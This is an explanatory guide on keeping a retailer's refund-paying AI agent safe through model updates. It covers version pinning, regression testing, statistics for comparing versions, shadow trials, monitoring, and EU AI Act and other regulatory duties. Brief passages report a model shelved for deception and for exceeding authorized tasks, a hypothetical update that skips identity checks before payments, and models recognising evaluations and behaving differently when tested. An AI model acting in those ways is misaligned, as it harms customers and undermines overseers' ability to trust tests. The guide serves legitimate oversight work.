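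Governments can remove a model with less warning. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). Companies that depended on either model went without it for 19 days. In such a case, the retailer could switch to a second model it had already tested, but a pinned version or notice period would not help.

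The next version may also not arrive as planned. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI caught this before release, but the case shows that a newer model can be worse at what a refund agent needs to do well. A retailer should not schedule its migration around a model that is not yet available.

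Providers also retire testing tools. OpenAI set a November 30 shutdown date for Evals, its service for testing models, and advised customers to move to another product. A retailer that keeps its test cases and results only in a provider's service could be unable to compare an old model with a new one after the service shuts down.

### Pinning or updating

The main argument for pinning is that earlier test results stay relevant. The retailer's 3,000 runs without a forbidden action support an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of such actions for the model it tested, but they are much weaker evidence for any other model. Pinning also lets the retailer choose when to switch models, so it can avoid doing so in the week before Christmas.

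Updating brings improvements that a pinned model never gets. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke far fewer rules on airline tasks. When Anthropic had two models review the code changes behind its caching bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Newer models may also be better at resisting instructions that attackers hide in emails or documents, but the retailer would have to test this on its own agent. Some security fixes do not require a new model. For example, Microsoft patches the software around a fixed model and states that this does not affect the model's answers.

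Waiting until the last moment to switch models makes the switch harder. The recommended successor to GPT-4o is GPT-6 Luna, so a company that has stayed on GPT-4o will skip several generations. Newer models may also lack settings the company relies on. Anthropic's newer models, for example, reject changes to "temperature", which controls randomness in word choice, so a harness that lowers it to get steadier answers would need rewriting.

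Microsoft recommends basing a system's model update policy on risk. High-risk or regulated systems should change models only by hand, after explicit certification. Important systems can update when the old version expires, and low-risk ones whenever a new default appears. The refund agent belongs in the high-risk group, while a tool that suggests newsletter subject lines can take each new default.

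The middle option is riskier than it looks, because the provider decides when the switch happens. When Microsoft moved the two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1, the new model had not previously been available for standard regional deployments, so a customer that had to keep its data in one region could not have tested it there before the switch. But if a customer opts out of automatic upgrades, its deployment stops working on the retirement date.

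Pinning the model version is the better default for an agent that moves money, provided the retailer starts testing a successor long before it has to switch. Rules that the payment tool enforces, such as the identity check, will still hold after the model changes.

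## Re-testing the agent at every change and watching it in between

Pinning a model gives the retailer time, but it must still replace the model eventually, and it will change the agent's prompt and tools more often than that. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without good tests find faults only in live use, where fixing one failure creates others. The retailer can avoid this by following the same steps at every change:

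1. Record the full configuration of the version now at work.
2. Decide in advance which changes trigger which tests.
3. Run the regression suite, a kept set of test cases, and score each category of risk separately.
4. Compare the new version with the old one, case by case.
5. Try the new version on copies of live requests, then on a small share of real ones.
6. Adopt it, or go back to the old version.

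### What to record and when to test

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends logging the version of the model, prompt, tool software and policy used in each run. The retailer should also log the reasoning setting, the harness version and the payment limits. An employee who finds a wrong refund from May can then see which version of the agent paid it, and an engineer can restore the last version that worked.

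Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose that software compute a hash of the prompt at every run and suspend the agent if the hash differs from the registered one. This catches unapproved edits to the prompt but not changes on the provider's servers, which leave the prompt as it was.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, reruns a frozen suite whenever the model, the prompt, the document search or a large part of the documents changes. For the refund agent, the triggers could look like this:

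| What changes | What the retailer runs |
|---|---|
| Model or reasoning setting | The whole suite, a fresh sample of requests, then copied and limited live traffic |
| Prompt or harness | The whole suite, then limited live traffic |
| A tool | Direct tests of the tool and its checkpoint, then the whole suite |
| Refund rules or product range | New cases and corrected answers, then the whole suite |
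| The model that grades the agent's emails | A set of emails that employees have already graded |

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) run every test on the bank Nubank's support agents before changing models. But they write in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a change to one step of a routine does not require re-testing the entire prompt.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests otherwise, since one added instruction about length contributed to worse coding. According to InfoQ, Anthropic now promises to run a broader set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that additions meant to improve a prompt moved format compliance, citations and instruction-following in different directions. The retailer should run all the cases where a program does the grading, since this costs little.

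A company also cannot save much by re-testing only the cases that seem likely to break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several ways of predicting which answers an update would break, including the old model's confidence, and none worked best across all types of task.

Badagi and colleagues warn that changing the model and the prompt together carries the highest risk, because nobody can tell which change caused a new fault. But a new model sometimes needs a new prompt. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data before answering. Adding an instruction to the prompt fixed this, and the agent then did better on every measure except conciseness. The retailer should therefore test the new model with the old prompt first, and then with the new prompt.

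### Production contracts and compatibility gates

Chishti and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, propose that a deployer write a "production contract" that states how the model must behave and sets a threshold for each requirement. When the model is updated, a compatibility gate compares its results in each risk category with the contract and blocks the update pending review if any category falls short.

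Their example is an assistant that writes code for business software. The last column below applies the same idea to refunds.

| Category in their example | Threshold | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code that uses a database | Over 95% of tests passed, plus some mandatory tests | At least 97% of ordinary requests decided correctly |
| Output in a fixed format | 100% correct | Every payment request in the format the tool expects |
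| Security | Zero violations | No attempt to pay without an identity check, overpay, use another card or reveal another customer's data |

The retailer can split a category further by type of customer. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on deploying language models, argues that limits on severe failures should hold for every affected group. An agent could meet the limit overall but exceed it for customers who write in a less common language.

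Chishti and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how many runs a gate needs. That number strongly affects how reliable the gate is. Suppose the first category has 100 cases and an agent must pass at least 96. An agent whose true success rate is 96% would fail the gate 37% of the time, while one with a true rate of 93% would pass about one time in six. The "zero violations" threshold is also weak if the suite has only 30 security cases, because an agent that meets it could still plausibly have a violation rate of 10%.

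### Comparing two versions on 200 cases

Suppose the retailer's suite has 200 deliberately difficult cases, on which both versions do worse than on ordinary requests.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 170 | 12 | 182 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The average rises from 91% to 92%, even though 12 cases that worked before now fail. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of upgrades to document search, makes this distinction by sorting cases into preserved, fixed and broken.

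The 1-point gain is also uncertain. It depends on the 26 cases where the versions disagree, and its standard error is √(12 + 14 − (14 − 12)²/200) ÷ 200, or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly −4 to +6 points. If the retailer tolerates only a loss of less than 2 points, this test does not show that the new version meets that limit.

About 560 cases with the same pattern would narrow the interval to 3 points on each side and just exclude a 2-point loss. But a larger sample may not show the same pattern, so even if the new version really is one point better, a test of 560 cases has only about an even chance of excluding that loss. For an 80% chance, the retailer would need about 1,130 cases. It would need far fewer if the two versions' results rarely differed. If they differed in only eight of 200 cases, the interval would be about 3 points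 on each side.

Now suppose that in five of the 12 broken cases, the new version requested a payment without checking the customer's identity. The retailer should block the update regardless of the average result, because requesting a payment without that check is forbidden, and 14 better answers elsewhere do not make it acceptable. A larger sample would not change the decision, because the five requests already show that the new version sometimes skips the check.

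The payment tool would have stopped all five payments. But a version of the agent that skips identity checks might also email order details to a stranger, which the payment tool would not stop. Repeating the five cases may help an engineer find the cause, but a pass on the second try should not clear the agent. The other seven cases are worth repeating to rule out chance.

Abbas and colleagues suggest also measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for instance from paying to asking an employee. This needs no answer key, so the retailer could calculate it for thousands of requests and inspect those whose outcome changed. It would miss a refund that grew from €60 to €600, because both outcomes are payments.

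### Setting the rule before drawing the sample

After seeing the results, a team can easily persuade itself that a 1-point gain was all it wanted. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, November 2026) proposes a rule to prevent this. The rule is meant for agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools, but the same principles can apply to a new model.

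The company first writes down the gain it requires on at least one main objective, the loss it tolerates on each ability it wants to protect, and the checks the new version must pass regardless of its scores. It then freezes the new version, draws fresh cases that nobody used to build it, and runs both the new and current versions on them.

The retailer might require the new version to raise the share of requests settled without an employee by at least 3 percentage points, accept a drop of up to 2 points in the share of correct decisions, and allow no attempts at forbidden actions. Under Lonkar's rule, the low end of the plausible range has to meet the threshold. A measured gain of 4 points with a range from 1 to 7 would therefore be inconclusive, and the retailer would keep the old version.

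Lonkar measures losses against a fixed reference version because small losses add up. If the retailer compared each version only with the last one, five updates that each lost 2 points could all pass and leave the agent 10 points worse.

The required gain makes less sense when a provider retires the old model, since the retailer can't keep using it. The retailer could drop that requirement but keep the tolerated loss and the mandatory checks, and hand the work to employees if the new version exceeds that loss or fails a check.

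Lonkar's formulas also require very large samples, because they assume little about how the scores vary. Ruling out the 2-point loss in the refund example would take about 8,200 cases with the basic formula, instead of 560. Lonkar would add more cases to check the grader, and still more for later updates, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. In Lonkar's planning example, testing the first update takes about 85,000 cases per measure, and testing the hundredth takes about 232,000.

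The evidence for the rule comes from simulations, not from a real agent. In one test, the grader overrated new versions by 25 points. At least one harmful update got through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten updates when the grader wasn't checked, and in none when it was. But when the cases used to check the grader were unrepresentative, a harmful update got through in every series. The retailer would do well to adopt the order of the steps, use the ordinary paired interval, and have employees or a program do the grading.

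### Copied requests, then real ones

In a shadow run for an update, the old version does the real work instead of employees. The new version handles the same cases, but the harness discards its payments and emails. The retailer gets 1,000 comparisons a day without risking any money, and employees need to read only the cases where the versions differ. Shadow runs test decisions better than conversations, because nobody answers if the new version asks the customer a question that the old one did not.

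A limited live trial fills this gap. Nubank starts new versions on 1% to 5% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 5% to 10% for 24 to 48 hours. For the retailer, 5% of traffic for 48 hours is only 100 requests. Even if none of them led to a forbidden action, the true rate of such actions could be as high as 3%. The retailer could instead shadow 3,000 requests first, then give the new version 5% of live requests for two weeks, with a payment limit of €50.

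It should assign requests to the two versions at random and compare them over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that conditions may shift during a trial and that this problem has received little formal study. If the new version went live in the week of a big sale, a rise in doubtful claims could look like a fault in the model.

Lonkar recommends setting the stop conditions beforehand, naming someone with the authority to stop the trial, and leaving the new version unchanged during the trial. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests automatic triggers such as data-leak alerts and an unusual mix of tool calls. For the refund agent, a fall in identity checks per payment request would be a good trigger.

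Rolling back restores the old software but doesn't recover refunds already paid. Lonkar therefore prefers shadow runs or approval over live trials for agents whose actions affect other systems. The retailer can't roll back once the provider has retired the old model, so the trial has to end before then. The retailer should rehearse the rollback, including the case where the only fallback is a second tested model or its own employees.

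Nubank's results suggest that tests before release can predict live performance. Across 11 versions of its card-delivery agent, those with fewer test failures also had more satisfied customers. The two best versions had failure rates about 20 to 25 points lower than the first, and their customer satisfaction score was 37 points higher. But these were all versions of a single agent, and later ones gained new tools, which would improve both test results and satisfaction. Satisfaction also doesn't reliably show whether a refund was correct, because customers are likely to be pleased with a €60 refund even if they weren't owed it.

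### Watching between changes

Some changes arrive without notice, so the retailer also has to watch the agent between the changes it knows about. Its employees already check 40 random refunds a day. If wrong refunds rose from five a day to 20, the employees would find about six a week instead of one or two, so it would take them some days to notice the increase.

Outcome measures cover every request and cost little. The retailer can track refund amounts, refusals, complaints, repeat contacts and cases passed to employees, and should look at them separately for each kind of request. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, each cause affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Some measures can also improve when the agent hasn't. Gupta and colleagues note that an agent's satisfaction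 score usually rises if it passes difficult cases to people.

A cheap check can show whether the model has changed. Language models assign probabilities to possible next words, and some providers return these on request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to check 189 model services every hour for more than four months, with only a few dozen words of text per check. The results suggested that undisclosed changes are widespread, although nobody could confirm the individual alarms. An alarm is a reason for the retailer to run its tests, since the check doesn't measure whether refunds have gotten worse.

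A fixed daily test set does give that information. Suppose the retailer runs the same 50 cases every night, and the agent normally has a 1% chance of failing each one. The rate of false alarms then depends on the rule for raising an alarm.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm each night if failures rise to 5% | If they rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more failures | 33 | 72% | 97% |
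| Three or more failures | 5 | 46% | 89% |
| Two or more failures, and again in an immediate second run | 3 | 52% | 93% |

If each alarm stopped the agent for a day, employees would have to decide 1,000 requests themselves each time, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes per request. They would waste almost 1,100 hours a year under the first rule and about 100 under the last. The second run requires only 50 more agent runs on the nights when the first one raises an alarm.

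Narayanan and Nagaraj also use two stages. A small deviation leads to a human review while the agent keeps working, and a large or lasting one takes the agent out of service. Their monitor compares the agent's written reasoning with reasoning recorded during validation. In their simulation, a badly calibrated version flagged about 90% of the healthy high-risk agents because it did not account for the different sizes of the samples it compared. The data were artificial, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about real agents, but other companies could easily make the same mistake.

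Checking too often also causes false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common method that repeats a significance test after every new observation. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but repeating it raised at least one in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone checks.

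Every incident should lead to a new test. Anthropic's training material recommends that the team responsible for an incident write the test, which then stays in the suite. Zhou likewise turns testers' successful attacks into permanent tests.

The incident can be hard to reproduce, because an agent may act differently the second time and the order records may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) records every step of a failed run, then reruns selected steps with new code while supplying the rest from the record. On six recorded failures, the resulting tests detected every unfixed fault and accepted every fix. A replay that reuses the old model's answers tests only the software around the model. To test a new model, the retailer has to call that model during the replay, and needs a simulated shop in case it requests something the record does not contain.

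### When to reduce autonomy or suspend the agent

The retailer's rules for moving the agent back a stage should also cover model changes and alarms:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts a forbidden action in live work | Stop payments until the retailer knows the cause |
| The model changes before testing is complete | Stop payments until the agent passes the suite, then cap refunds at €50 until the other tests are done |
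| The daily set raises an alarm in two runs | Stop payments and run the whole suite |
| An outcome measure moves without explanation | Cap refunds at €50 and double the daily sample |
| The provider announces a retirement date | Keep the current limits and start testing a successor |

Moving the agent back to supervised work is a weaker response than it seems, because people approve most of what an agent proposes. Employees should decide doubtful cases before they see the agent's answer. If that takes too much time, a lower payment limit gives more dependable protection.

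Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter rule for banks. Whenever an agent's base model changes, the bank would suspend the agent immediately and reinstate it only after it passes validation again. They allow no exceptions for the two highest of their three risk tiers. The argument for this is that the old evidence comes from a different model, and that people can always cite a deadline or a busy season to justify an exception.

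Suspending the agent would give the retailer's employees about 33 extra hours of work a day. That is 100 hours if testing takes three days, and almost 1,900 if the agent stays out of service for the full 56-day routine. At €30 an hour, each day costs about €1,000. If every wrong refund were for the highest amount the agent may pay alone, an untested model would have to pay wrongly in about 1.2% more cases than the old one before suspension saved as much as it cost. This estimate leaves out data breaches and wrongly refused customers, which strengthen the case for suspension. It also leaves out employees' mistakes, which weaken the case, especially when 1,000 extra requests arrive without warning.

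The rule makes most sense when the model behind a working agent has already changed, as happens when a provider redirects requests to a newer one. A retailer that has pinned a version can keep the tested agent running while it tests the successor, so it has no reason to suspend the agent. Most of the disruption therefore falls on companies that let the provider choose the model. A company that followed each of Google's four Gemini 4 releases this autumn could have faced four suspensions in about five weeks. The rule also works only if the company notices the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj's system queries the provider for the version that is running, so it would miss a change the provider didn't disclose.

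### How re-testing can mislead

A test suite goes out of date as the agent's work changes. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that a version tested on yesterday's work may not cope with today's, as new tools and user behavior appear. If the retailer starts selling furniture, a suite written for kettle orders has no case in which one of four parcels is missing. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a kept set of cases and a fresh one. The kept set shows whether old faults have returned, and the fresh set shows how the agent handles current requests.

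Teams can also tune an agent to its tests. An engineer might add one sentence to the prompt for each of the 12 broken cases. The agent would then pass all 12, but might still fail a similar request worded differently. The final decision needs to be based on cases that nobody used while adjusting the agent, as it was before the first release. For incidents, the retailer can write 20 variants of each one and hide 10 of them from the engineers.

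If the grader is a model, it can change too. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed the same scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points for one model and 53 for the other. If a retailer's email scores dropped this much because the grader had changed, the retailer might roll back an agent that was still working well.

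Newer graders are not always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three openly available models graded research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written comments were still specific to each proposal. The paper recommends about 200 trial gradings before anyone relies on a new grader. If the scores have only shifted up or down, the company can adjust for that. If the new grader ranks the items differently, the company has to grade everything again. If it no longer separates good from bad, the company should not use it.

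A small set of answers already graded by people can reveal such changes. The answers stay the same, so if their scores change, the grader must have changed. Li used this method to tell a changed grader from a changed product, and correctly identified an unannounced new version of the grader in all 60 runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that re-scoring 20 essays caught four of five shifts.

Even a stable grader makes mistakes. On four of Nubank's tests, the tuned graders agreed with the majority of three human analysts in only 73% to 89% of cases. That is another reason to use model graders only for the emails.

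Finally, the agent may behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model might behave well because it expects someone to be checking, or badly because it concludes that a simulated action has no consequences. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

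It is unclear how much this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that stated they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. The retailer's comparison of versions is at particular risk if the new version recognizes tests more often than the old one, because the same cases would then not test both versions equally fairly.

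Realistic test cases help because an agent can easily tell it is being tested when order number 0001 comes from a customer called Test Customer. Shadow runs use real requests, so they are harder to recognize as tests, provided the simulated payment tool gives the same replies as the real one. If an agent breaks more rules in audited live work than in testing, the retailer should trust the live results.

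### The cost in runs and staff time

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs for each type of task. With 50 types of task and $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. But the paper's experiments cost only $227 for 7,605 runs on five models, or about 3 cents a run. A run that handles a refund with four tool calls should cost much closer to 3 cents than to $5.

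For the refund agent, a change of model might require the following. The staff times assume two minutes per decision, two employees per answer, and a shadow run in which the versions differ on 3% of requests.

| Test | Agent runs | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 kept cases, both versions | 400 | – |
| The 26 cases with different results, five more times per version | 260 | 2 |
| 560 fresh cases, both versions | 1,120 | 37 |
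| 300 new test customers who press the agent to skip the identity check | 300 | 5 |
| 3,000 live requests in a shadow run | 3,000 | 6 |
| Total | 5,080 | 50 |

At 3 cents a run, the total comes to about $150. At Bhardwaj's higher prices, it would be $25,000 to $76,000, and the retailer would have to cut costs. It could check the results as they come in, using a statistical test designed for this, and stop testing once they are clear. Bhardwaj reports that this saved 78% of runs.

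The tests can be quick once the answers exist. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that the editing-software company Descript tests each model change on real user projects and gets results on quality, cost and speed in under six hours. The retailer's slowest step is having employees write the answers for the fresh cases, so it should draw those cases as soon as it has frozen the new version.

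Watching the agent takes more staff time than re-testing it. Running 50 cases every night is 18,250 runs a year, or about $550 at 3 cents each. But checking 40 refunds a day at two minutes each takes almost 490 hours a year, about as much staff time as ten model changes.

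## What laws and supervisors ask when the agent keeps changing

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for, not by how much they do alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs for recruitment and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Paying refunds is not a high-risk use, so in December 2026 a retailer whose agent pays them without approval has few obligations under EU law. From December 2027, a retailer whose agent ranks job applicants will have many more, even if a recruiter makes every final choice.

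Suppose the retailer also buys a hiring agent that ranks 2,000 applications a year for shop jobs and drafts shortlists for a recruiter. Comparing the two agents shows what the law adds.

### What applies now and what waits

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Nine days before the deadline, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the rules. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

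| Duty in the AI Act | Starts | Refund agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | February 2025, reworded July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Make clear that people are dealing with AI (Article 50) | August 2026 | Yes | If it talks to applicants |
| Human oversight (Article 14) and deployers' duties (Article 26) | December 2027 | No | Yes |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | In effect, December 2027 | No | Yes |
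| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | In effect, December 2027 | No | Yes |

The postponement does not mention Articles 43 and 72, but both cover only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems are postponed, so the two articles have nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

Article 4 requires the retailer to take measures that help its staff understand the AI they work with, but it does not require the retailer to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding. A short course on the agent's known mistakes for the people who approve refunds would be a sensible start.

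Under Article 50, users must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, as the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* explains. This duty falls on the company that develops the system, so if the retailer built its own refund agent, it must make sure customers know software is answering them.

Even before 2027, EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect a person, which can include rejecting a job application. A level 5 hiring agent, which rejects applicants without human review, could therefore break the law today.

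### Oversight, logs and monitoring

Article 14 sets design requirements that the developer of a high-risk system must meet. For the hiring agent, the developer is the agent vendor. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to overrule the system and stop it safely.

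The article does not require a person to approve every action. The hiring agent could rank all 2,000 applications without pausing for approval, as long as a recruiter can follow what it is doing, change the ranking and stop the agent. The law therefore does not specify where to place approval checkpoints.

Making people aware of automation bias may not help much. When harmful requests are rare, people approve most of them, and a warning does not change how many requests they have to review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and so does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The vendor can put a warning on the recruiter's screen, but the retailer decides how much time the recruiter has for each applicant.

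Article 26 covers the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the retailer would have to:

- use the hiring agent as the vendor's instructions say
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- tell employees' representatives and affected employees before using such a system at work
- tell applicants that a high-risk system helps decide about them
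- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
- tell the vendor and the authorities, and stop using the agent, if it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk
- report serious incidents immediately

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. If the vendor changes the model in March and an applicant ranked by the old model complains in November, the retailer may have deleted every record of how that model ranked people. The retailer would do better to keep the logs from before each model change until complaints about that period are unlikely, as far as data protection rules allow.

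Article 72 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires the vendor to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still complies. Deployers can supply some of that data. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan by September 2, 2027, but it no longer has to impose a standard plan.

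### When a new model makes a new system

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification makes a high-risk system legally new, so it needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose that the assessment covered.

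The refund agent is not a high-risk system under the Act, so replacing its model cannot be a substantial modification of one, even if the new model behaves badly. But if the retailer let the agent assess which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in installments, the agent would be doing a form of credit scoring. The retailer would then count as the provider of a high-risk system, even if the model and the software stayed the same.

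For the hiring agent, the answer depends on what the vendor wrote down at the start. Suppose the original assessment allows for model updates on two conditions. Accuracy on 1,000 past applications may fall by no more than 2 percentage points, and the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist may fall by no more than 3 points in any age group. The vendor then tests a new model:

| Measure | Old model | New model | Allowed fall | Result |
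|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings that match the recruiters' answers | 88% | 91% | 2 points | Within the plan |
| Qualified applicants over 50 on the shortlist | 160 of 200 (80%) | 142 of 200 (71%) | 3 points | Outside the plan |

Although the new model is more accurate overall, the update is probably a substantial modification because the model treats older applicants worse than the assessment allowed. If the second figure had been 78%, the update would probably have counted as routine. If the assessment had never mentioned model updates, the vendor would find it harder to argue that the update was routine with either figure.

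Schnurr works through similar changes to a retailer's hiring tool. Several have no clear answer.

| Change to the hiring tool | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It starts to rank employees for promotion, using attendance data and video analysis | Likely, if the assessment did not cover this |
| The vendor replaces the model, and accuracy changes significantly | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated it |
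| The vendor retrains it on the latest year of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between groups |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the settings | Unclear, though no code has changed |
| The retailer uses it for all jobs, not just entry-level ones | Unclear |

In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which updates the rule covers. Schnurr wants them to exclude routine updates, and suggests a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. His paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all three of which would benefit from a narrow reading of the rule. The periodic check, however, could bring more updates under the rule, and it is consistent with the argument for measuring every version of an agent against a fixed reference.

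The hiring agent's vendor would do any new assessment itself, because among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. Under the EU's general product rules, a company also need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect. But a new model can affect nearly everything an agent does, so the vendor could seldom reuse much of its earlier testing.

The legal duties depend on who makes the change. A vendor that replaces the model has to reassess the agent. If the retailer replaces the model in its own copy and the change is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties. The original vendor must then supply information and technical access, and since July 2026 the Act has listed failure to cooperate among the breaches that can lead to a fine. But Schnurr finds no direct duty to tell the original vendor when a company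 modifies a system. The retailer should therefore write the notice it needs into its contracts, including notice of a change to the underlying model.

Agents fit this scheme poorly because many of them never had an assessed purpose. A general assistant might start comparing job candidates because an HR employee asked it to, or because it chose that step while pursuing a broader goal. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes suits deliberate decisions by a company better than purposes that emerge from an agent's own behavior. Splitting the work between agents is unlikely to exempt a company from the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk category to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If one agent summarizes CVs, another scores them and a third sends rejections, together they are still doing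 recruitment.

### Older systems and forced updates

A model change can also bring an older system under the Act. Under the European Union's postponement, the high-risk rules still will not apply to a private company's system already in use before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent that the retailer starts using in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from them for years.

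However, model providers may retire a model with 60 days' notice. If the hiring agent's model is retired in mid-2028, the vendor has to replace it. The regulation does not settle whether a new model is a significant change to the agent's "design", and a cautious vendor would assume that it can be. The exemption suits machines that stay as they were built, but for an agent that runs on another company's model, it may last only until that model is retired.

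### Guidance for agents

Guidance written for agents is closer to the retailer's daily problems, but it is not binding. IMDA's framework in Singapore recommends that companies limit what an agent can reach, make people accountable for it, and put approval checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends testing the agent before release, introducing it gradually and continuing to monitor it. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies, is also non-binding advice.

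In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Several match controls that the refund agent already has:

| Principle | The refund agent's control |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | A payment key that works only for the original card |
| Traceable identity | Its own login, separate from any employee's |
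| Validated deployment | An acceptance test before release |
| Interruptibility | A rehearsed shutdown that revokes its credentials |

The companion report acknowledges that some principles are better established in practice than others, and that work on groups of agents is still at the research stage. It also finds that no single company in the chain can ensure an agent is safe. Voluntary guidance alone cannot fix that, because it gives the retailer no right to see the provider's test results.

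### Banks and changing models

Bank supervisors have dealt with changing models for much longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that shaped how banks manage the models behind loans and trading. Under it, banks should have people independent of the developers validate each model, revalidate it after a material change, and review it at least once a year. Banks should also test models they buy from vendors and plan for what to do if a vendor withdraws one. Such guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners can act when a bank's practices are unsafe.

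Most of this applies to agents too, including the plan for a withdrawn model, but yearly reviews are too infrequent. A bank that reviewed its agent every January could have missed all four of Google's autumn releases. The approach also depends on the bank knowing when a model has changed, which it may not always know if a provider hosts the model. Zhou notes that if an update changes behavior significantly, a company with regulated software may need to reassess the software or even notify its regulator.

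Under the AI Act, a bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial law also meets the duty to monitor a high-risk system. A bank whose agent scores loan applicants would not need to build a second monitoring process for it.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device rules let companies avoid seeking a new approval for every update. When a company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a device that contains AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

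The EU's definition of a substantial modification leads to a similar place, since it exempts changes that the first assessment foresaw. A retailer could borrow the idea for its refund agent even though no law requires it. Its plan might read:

| Part of the plan | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | A newer model from the same provider, with the same tools, permissions and payment limits |
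| Changes not covered | New tools, higher limits, new kinds of decision |
| Tests | The kept cases, fresh cases, and a shadow run on 3,000 live requests |
| Conditions | No attempt at a forbidden action, and a loss of less than 2 points in correct decisions |
| If it fails | Keep the old version, or hand the work to employees if the provider has retired it |

The plan sets the conditions before the results arrive, and it also saves time because a manager can approve it once instead of repeating the whole debate at every release.

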